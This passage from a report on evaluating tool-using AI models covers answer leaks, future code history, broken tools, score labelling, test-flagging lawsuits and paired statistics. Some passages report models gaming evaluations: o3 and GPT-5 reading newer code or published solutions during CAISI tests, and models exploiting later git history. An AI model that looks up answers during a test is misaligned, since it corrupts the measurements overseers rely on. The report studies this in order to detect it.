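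The collection therefore leaves out about a third of the benchmark, possibly including many of the questions that are hardest to research. *UniACE* (2026) uses GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to search for new pages to replace the missing ones. This restores questions, but it may favour models that search in similar ways to those two.

An evaluation that freezes its documents also has to keep the search engine the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with one that matches meaning. The size of the document collection can matter too. When Chen and colleagues made it nearly 100 times larger, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. *CORE* (2026) uses a collection of about 553 million documents, so searching it is closer in difficulty to searching the web.

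A carefully chosen source can still contain the answers. Wang and colleagues found no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions with Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, they found leaks for 78%. Evaluators need to check a collection against the particular benchmark, as an exam board would check that its handbook didn't contain the worked solutions.

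### Code that already contains the fix

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a copy of the project from before the fix and has to repair the bug. Projects usually come with a history of every change, and if the copy includes later history, the model can look up the programmers' fix. Cutting off the network doesn't prevent this, because the answer is already inside the sandbox.

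In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found history from after the tasks' starting points in the public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark with 731 such tasks. They tested 17 models with that later history in place and again after removing it.

| Model | Later history available | Later history removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
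| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

The 12 models not in the table all changed by less than 2 points, so the leak distorted comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Qwen3-Coder Next was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 with the later history available and 7 points behind with it removed. The effect depended on how often a model looked through the history. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history, it scored 17 points higher than it did with the later history removed.

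A model can spoil a measurement by looking up solutions even if it breaks no stated rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, found cases of this when it reviewed the logs of its own tests. It had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software they needed, and in two of 498 tasks o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code. On a security benchmark of 40 tasks, three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 relied on published solutions. People confirmed each case, but the review may have missed others. NIST's definition of cheating covers more than broken instructions, and NIST doesn't try to judge whether the model understood that a solution was out of bounds.

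Removing only the later history keeps the task realistic, since a programmer fixing the bug at the time could have read the earlier changes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a stricter set-up that removes all history and leaves only the faulty version. In a variant that kept the full history, a model found an earlier change with the same pattern as the fix and copied it almost line for line. The stricter set-up prevents this but removes information that a real programmer would use.

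*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval and the main commands for reading a project's history. Where the harness can't block those commands, it counts a successful run as a failure if the commands appear in the run's log. This rule is easy to enforce but also penalizes harmless reading. *FrogNano* (2026) instead reviews logs by separating changes made before the task's starting point from those made after it. It doesn't count text that was already in the project at that point as a leak, even if the text matches part of the fix.

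### Tools that fail or go unused

The opposite fault is to permit a tool that the model can't properly use. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected the same model and harness to a coding benchmark in two ways. With a bare connection, the system solved 19.3% of tasks, and the grader couldn't apply 69.1% of its changes to the project. With a complete connection, it solved 71.2%, and the grader couldn't apply fewer than 1.5% of its changes. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model was bad at programming.

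An unfamiliar tool can have a similar but milder effect. Gupta and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better with separate tools that did the same jobs.

Some models don't use a working tool. Chen and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to search, but it searched less than once per question on average and scored about 10%. When they put the supporting documents in its prompt, it scored 83%. The model could use the evidence but rarely searched for it, so its 10% was close to a closed-book score.

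The 10% is a fair result if deciding to search is one of the skills being tested. If the tool was broken, though, the model had no chance to use it, so the evaluator should repair it and rerun the questions. Logs can also reveal the use of a tool that was meant to be unavailable, such as the suspected code use in the MedCalc-Bench baseline.

### Checking the logs of 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 medical questions with web search, and it gets 78 right. The evaluator can check the logs in six steps:

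1. Before the run, test each tool with a question that the model can't answer without it.
2. After the run, sort the questions by whether the model never called the tool, called it without success, or got a usable result.
3. Search the retrieved text for the questions and answers, and have a person read every match.
4. Block the leaks and repair the faults, then run all the affected questions again, including those the model got right.
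5. Read some of the logs that raised no alarm, to look for leaks that the search missed.
6. Recalculate the score, keeping the original results.

The first step goes well, but the search service fails partway through the run. These are the invented results of the second step:

| What happened | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model never searched | 14 | 9 |
| Every search failed | 10 | 4 |
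| At least one search worked | 76 | 65 |

For the third step, the evaluator could look for long runs of identical words. *Agent2World* (2025) reports finding no run of ten words shared by the retrieved text and the correct solutions. Such a check misses paraphrases and can't work on an answer as short as "490 mg". CAISI has language models review its logs, using a list of known risks, examples of what to include and exclude, and a flag for other unintended solutions.

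Here the checks flag 12 of the 76 questions where search worked. A person reviews them and finds four false alarms, such as a question where the flagged page is a drug's official label, which the model was supposed to find. For the other eight, the flagged pages reproduce the test question with its answer. The model got all eight right, but gets only five right when those pages are blocked. The evaluator also repairs the search service and reruns the ten questions where every search had failed. The model now gets eight of them right instead of four.

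The evaluator makes no change to the 14 questions on which the system ran no search, because the tool was available and the claim is about how the whole system performs. That leaves 64 unflagged logs from questions where search worked. If three of them contained leaks, a random sample of 20 would miss all three about 32% of the time, so finding nothing in such a sample would be only mildly reassuring. Since there are only 64 logs, the evaluator reads them all and finds no more leaks.

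The corrected score is 78 − 8 + 5 − 4 + 8, or 79. It is close to the original because the leaks had added three correct answers and the broken searches had removed four. If a second model had been tested with the same leaks but no outage, its original score would have been three points too high, while the first model's was one point too low.

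## Reporting and comparing scores earned under different rules

Two systems can both score 79% on the same questions even if one searched the web and the other answered from memory. Anyone comparing them needs to know which one searched. American testing companies used to handle this problem by "flagging", or marking the score report of any candidate who had taken a test under non-standard conditions. Most of them stopped after two long legal disputes.

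### The end of flagging

Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, a business school admission test, with extra time and a special computer. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) marked reports like his "SCORES OBTAINED UNDER SPECIAL CONDITIONS", according to Quimbee's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Services*. The business schools he applied to rejected him, and he sued in July 1999 (Education Week, *Special Education*, 2002). He and two disability organizations argued that flagging scores this way was discriminatory and discouraged people from asking for accommodations they needed.

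The judge dismissed one claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act but allowed another to proceed, along with claims under other federal and state laws. The two sides settled in December 2000, so the court never ruled on whether flagging was legal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service*). Reeder, writing for the American Council of the Blind, reported that from October 2001 ETS would stop flagging scores earned with extra time on the four tests it controlled: the GMAT, the GRE, a test of English for foreign students and a test for teachers.

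The College Board owned the SAT, so the settlement left the question of flagging SAT scores to a panel of experts that the two sides chose together. A majority of the panel recommended ending the flags, and the College Board dropped them in October 2003.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) kept flagging extra-time scores for longer. With each one, it sent law schools a letter to tell them that the applicant had a disability and that the score did not mean the same as other people's. California passed a law against this. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Education Code*, LSAC may not tell a school that a candidate had an accommodation, or leave out information in a way that lets the school work it out. LSAC challenged the law, partly on free speech grounds, and lost. Kempfer (2014), in *Law School Admissions Council v. California*, explains that the appeal court found the law served a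 legitimate interest in reducing discrimination.

A California agency and the US Justice Department also sued LSAC over its flags and its handling of requests for accommodations. LSAC settled in 2014. It agreed to permanently stop flagging extra time and to pay $7.73 million, most of it to compensate more than 6,000 people who had asked for accommodations (U.S. Department of Justice's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment*). LSAC denied all the allegations, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree* records that nobody had ruled on their merits. Four years later a federal court held LSAC in contempt for breaking the court's orders on accommodations and extended the decree by two years, according to the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing's *Federal Court Holds Law School Admission Council in Contempt* (2018).

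### Did the flags tell schools something they needed to know?

The case for flagging is that a score earned with extra time may not mean the same as one earned without it. The best evidence comes from LSAC's own research. *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, a forum post by lsat4life, quotes LSAC's conclusion that extra-time scores "are not comparable" to ordinary ones. Students who had extra time tended to get lower first-year law school grades than their scores predicted. LSAC found no substantial evidence of a problem with accommodations that did not change the time limit.

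LSAC approved 5,802 requests for extra time on the LSAT in 2018–19 and 27,186 in 2024–25, according to *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026). Candidates who first took the test without accommodations and then with them most often gained about 7 points, on a scale from 120 to 180. Those who had accommodations both times most often gained 2. Kelly and Morgan note that the first group's gains may be large because their first scores were too low. The 5-point difference between the groups could therefore reflect an unfair advantage or the removal of a barrier.

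Opponents of flagging had two main objections. Only people with disabilities could get extra time, so the flag disclosed a disability to every school that saw it. The flag also implied that the scores were not comparable, which the evidence hadn't established.

*The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002), the report of the panel's majority, develops both points. It cites findings that colleges admitted fewer students with flagged scores than they should have. To assess comparability, it examines how far students' college grades fell short of what the SAT predicted. Among students with learning disabilities who had extra time, the shortfall was 0.21 standard deviations for men and 0.02 for women. But it was 0.22 for African American men in general, and nobody flagged their scores.

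This is a good argument against using a flag to correct for prediction errors. It is less convincing as an argument that the scores are comparable, because African American men mostly took the SAT under the ordinary rules, whereas the flag recorded a real difference in conditions. Gregg and colleagues admitted that the evidence was mixed. The 1999 edition of the *Standards*, which they quote, says to omit the flag when there is credible evidence of comparability, and otherwise to give specific information about the change if the law permits. Read literally, that favours telling schools about the extra time. The majority put more weight on the harm to candidates, which seems reasonable when the evidence is mixed and a mistake would mostly harm one side.

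The error may also lie outside the test. Derek Muller, a law professor quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Muller*, asks why extra time helps on the LSAT but not necessarily on law school exams. He suggests that the two may test people under different conditions.

Although flagging has disappeared, the law on it is not fully settled. The Justice Department maintains that the Act prohibits flagging, but both big cases ended in settlements. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that flagging does not automatically break the Act. The California Court of Appeal cited that case in *Law School Admission Council, Inc. v. State* (2014).

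### Labelling AI scores

The strongest objection to flagging scores, that a flag can disclose a test taker's disability and expose them to discrimination, doesn't apply to AI models. "Took the test with web search" describes a choice the evaluator made.

The worry about presuming that scores aren't comparable also applies to AI evaluation, though less strongly. If only the scores earned with tools have an asterisk, readers may assume that closed-book scores are the real ones, which is wrong if they want to know how a product will perform. Evaluators can avoid this by labelling every score the same way, including those earned without tools.

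Companies may want to keep parts of a harness secret, and a published list of blocked sites could help someone find leaked answers. These are reasons to withhold the code or the list, but not to hide the fact that the model could search.

A label also has to be specific. ETS's wording didn't tell a business school whether a candidate had large print or twice the usual time. "With tools" is just as vague, since it could mean a calculator or a team of agents with the live web. A useful report for the hospital's dosing assistant might look like this, with invented details:

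| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, highest reasoning setting, no other model answering in its place |
| Tools | Drug database search and a calculator, with no web access or code execution |
| Reference sources | A frozen copy of the hospital's database from 1 November |
| Harness | The hospital's own, version 2.1, with the instructions attached |
| Budget | 60 seconds and 20,000 tokens per question |
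| Attempts | One answer per question, averaged over five runs |
| Actual tool use | Searched on 93% of questions, and 2% of searches failed |
| Leak checks | Searched all logs for the test questions and found none |
| Questions and marking | 200 questions with written answers, marked by two pharmacists |
| Score | 88%, compared with 62% closed-book on the same questions |

The row on actual tool use would show cases like Qwen3-32B, which could search but rarely did. The marking row matters because a test's format can affect which models do well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

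Even a full label describes only the test as a whole. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should also publish the result for each question, along with the model's response and the test conditions. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each record has a field for the tools the model had and keeps the original question separate from the prompt the model received. Publishing questions and answers makes leaks more likely, but the researchers consider this risk manageable. If a benchmark depends on secret questions, its developers could still publish results by question number without the text.

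### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how much current reports vary. Its makers tested each question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This helps explain the very low scores at the exam's release in early 2025, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. By late October 2026, the top score in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* was 70.0%, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

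LLM Reference states that the model answered the full set of questions at its maximum reasoning setting. It lists both "harness" and "evaluator" as "Not recorded". A reader can't tell from the entry which tools the model had, how many tokens it could use or whether anyone checked for leaks.

Anthropic gave much more detail for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested with and without tools earlier in 2026. A summary page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the tools (search, page retrieval and code execution) and a limit of 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the benchmark, used a second model to read every log, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had retrieved it from such a source.

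The table puts those results beside some from February, which come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8% | 42.8% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |

Tools added far less to Mythos Preview's score than to the other models' scores. It had less room to improve, but that only partly explains the gap, because tools removed just 18% of its errors, compared with 30% of Kimi K2.5's. It may already have known much of what the other models had to look up. The stricter treatment of leaks in its evaluation could also have lowered its score with tools, though probably not by much if leaks were as rare as Han and colleagues found with Perplexity's agents. The companies used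 different harnesses, so the table isn't enough to separate these explanations.

Wizwand ranks scores earned with and without tools in a single list. Kimi K2.5 comes first with 51.8%, earned with tools, and Gemini 3 Pro appears further down with 37.2%, earned without them. Without tools, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.5%, behind both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Wizwand marks each entry with its tool rule, so a careful reader can tell the two kinds of score apart, but someone who copies only the top model and its score will wrongly suggest that Kimi K2.5 beat the others under the same rules.

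Some leaderboards also mix scores on all of HLE with scores on only the questions without images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* gives this as one reason for starting a separate leaderboard. Another is that the official leaderboard concentrated on models without tools.

A harness can even pass a question to a different model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that refuse some questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and it can hand these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 with this fallback switched on, it recorded a handover in about 8% of tasks across its benchmarks. On HLE, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and finished with 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's own answers earned between 44 of those 53 points, if Opus 4.8 got all the refused questions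 right, and all 53, if it got them all wrong. Fable 5 dropped significantly in rankings when testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately.

The heading of Artificial Analysis' page on the November release, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, includes both the reasoning setting and the words "Default Fallback". The page also lists an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. The fallback matters when comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

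### When tools reverse the order of two models

In the HLE results, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GLM-4.7 by 0.3 points without tools but lost to it by 2 points with them. Before drawing conclusions from a reversal this small, an evaluator has to ask whether chance could have caused it.

Suppose two new models, A and B, answer the same 200 questions. Closed-book, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. With tools, A scores 80% and B scores 78%. These scores alone may not justify reporting that B knows more but A is better with tools.

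The usual way to check is to compare each gap with its standard error, which estimates how much the gap would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. A gap of about two standard errors or more is fairly unlikely to be due to chance alone. For two independent scores p and q on n questions each, the standard error of the gap is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

For the closed-book scores, this gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or 4.7 points, so B's 10-point lead is about 2.1 standard errors. With tools, the standard error is 4.1 points, so A's 2-point lead is only about 0.5 standard errors. There is reasonable evidence that B is better from memory, but almost none that A is better with tools.

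A gained 20 points with tools and B gained 8. The 12-point difference is about 1.9 standard errors if all four scores are independent, so tools probably narrow the gap, but it isn't clear that they reverse it.

However, the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the sample happens to contain a lot of questions that are hard for every model, both scores fall and the gap may hardly change. The formula above ignores this, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the gap.

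A paired analysis compares the models question by question. Suppose the results break down like this:

| Result | Closed-book | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 110 | 150 |
| Only A right | 10 | 10 |
| Only B right | 30 | 6 |
| Neither right | 50 | 34 |

The questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't show which is better. All the evidence is in the middle two rows. If a is the number that only A got right and b the number that only B got right, the standard error of the gap is

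√[a + b − (a − b)²/n] / n

This gives 3.1 points closed-book and 2.0 points with tools. B's closed-book lead is now 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence, but A's lead with tools is still only 1.0 standard error. A fair coin tossed 16 times would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time.

If the same pattern continued, the evaluator would need about 800 questions for A's 2-point lead to reach two standard errors, or about 3,300 if the scores were treated as independent. Pairing the scores can save a lot of money when a model takes 44 minutes per question.

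How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. If their closed-book results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 92 questions instead of 40, and the standard error would go back up to 4.7 points. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the average scores, which is a practical reason to publish results for each question.

Both calculations account only for chance in which questions the evaluator chose. Models also give different answers on different runs, so it helps to repeat the test and average the results for each question. Neither the calculations nor the averaging corrects for different test conditions, such as A having a better search engine.

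### Claims that a model "passed" a human exam

In a common method for setting a pass mark, named after the psychologist William Angoff, judges imagine candidates who are only just good enough to pass and estimate what share of them would get each question right. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark. If the exam is closed-book, the judges are estimating how people would do from memory.

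Suppose the 200 questions above come from a closed-book licensing exam with a pass mark of 65%. Model B passes with or without tools. Model A fails closed-book with 60% but passes with tools, scoring 80%. A headline that A "passed the licensing exam" would be misleading, because a human candidate who used a search engine would be disqualified.

The 80% is still a real result, but 65% is the wrong mark to compare it with. To set a new mark, the judges would have to estimate how well barely qualified people would do with the same tools, or the exam board could test such people with them. If those people averaged 82%, both models would fall short of the new mark. As with the calculators Lawrence and Dorans studied, a standard set under one rule doesn't automatically apply under another.

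It is hard to guess how far the pass mark should move. With a fixed pass mark of 75% on Imperial College's basic science exam, the average student would have failed in the closed-book year and passed in the open-book year. But the median on the college's final-year exam didn't change, so a new pass mark there might have been close to the old one.

Human candidates sometimes have more help than the model. Doctors, for example, can now consult references in their recertification assessments. If a model matched their scores closed-book, that would be impressive evidence of what its weights contain.

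Matching the rules removes only one of the problems with comparing model and human scores. A model may have seen past papers in training, including the answers to questions that the exam board has reused. Examiners also rely on what else is usually true of people who pass. Someone who passes a bar exam has normally spent three years at law school and can ask a client a sensible question. A model with the same mark may lack skills that nearly every human candidate has, so evidence about what passing candidates can do doesn't apply to it.

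LSAC tested its extra-time scores against law school grades, and an evaluator can similarly check whether models with higher exam scores also do better at the work the licence covers. Until someone does, it is safer to report the result without the word "passed". For model A, an accurate report would be "With search and code execution, the model scored 80% on an exam that people take closed-book, where the pass mark is 65%. Without tools, it scored 60%."
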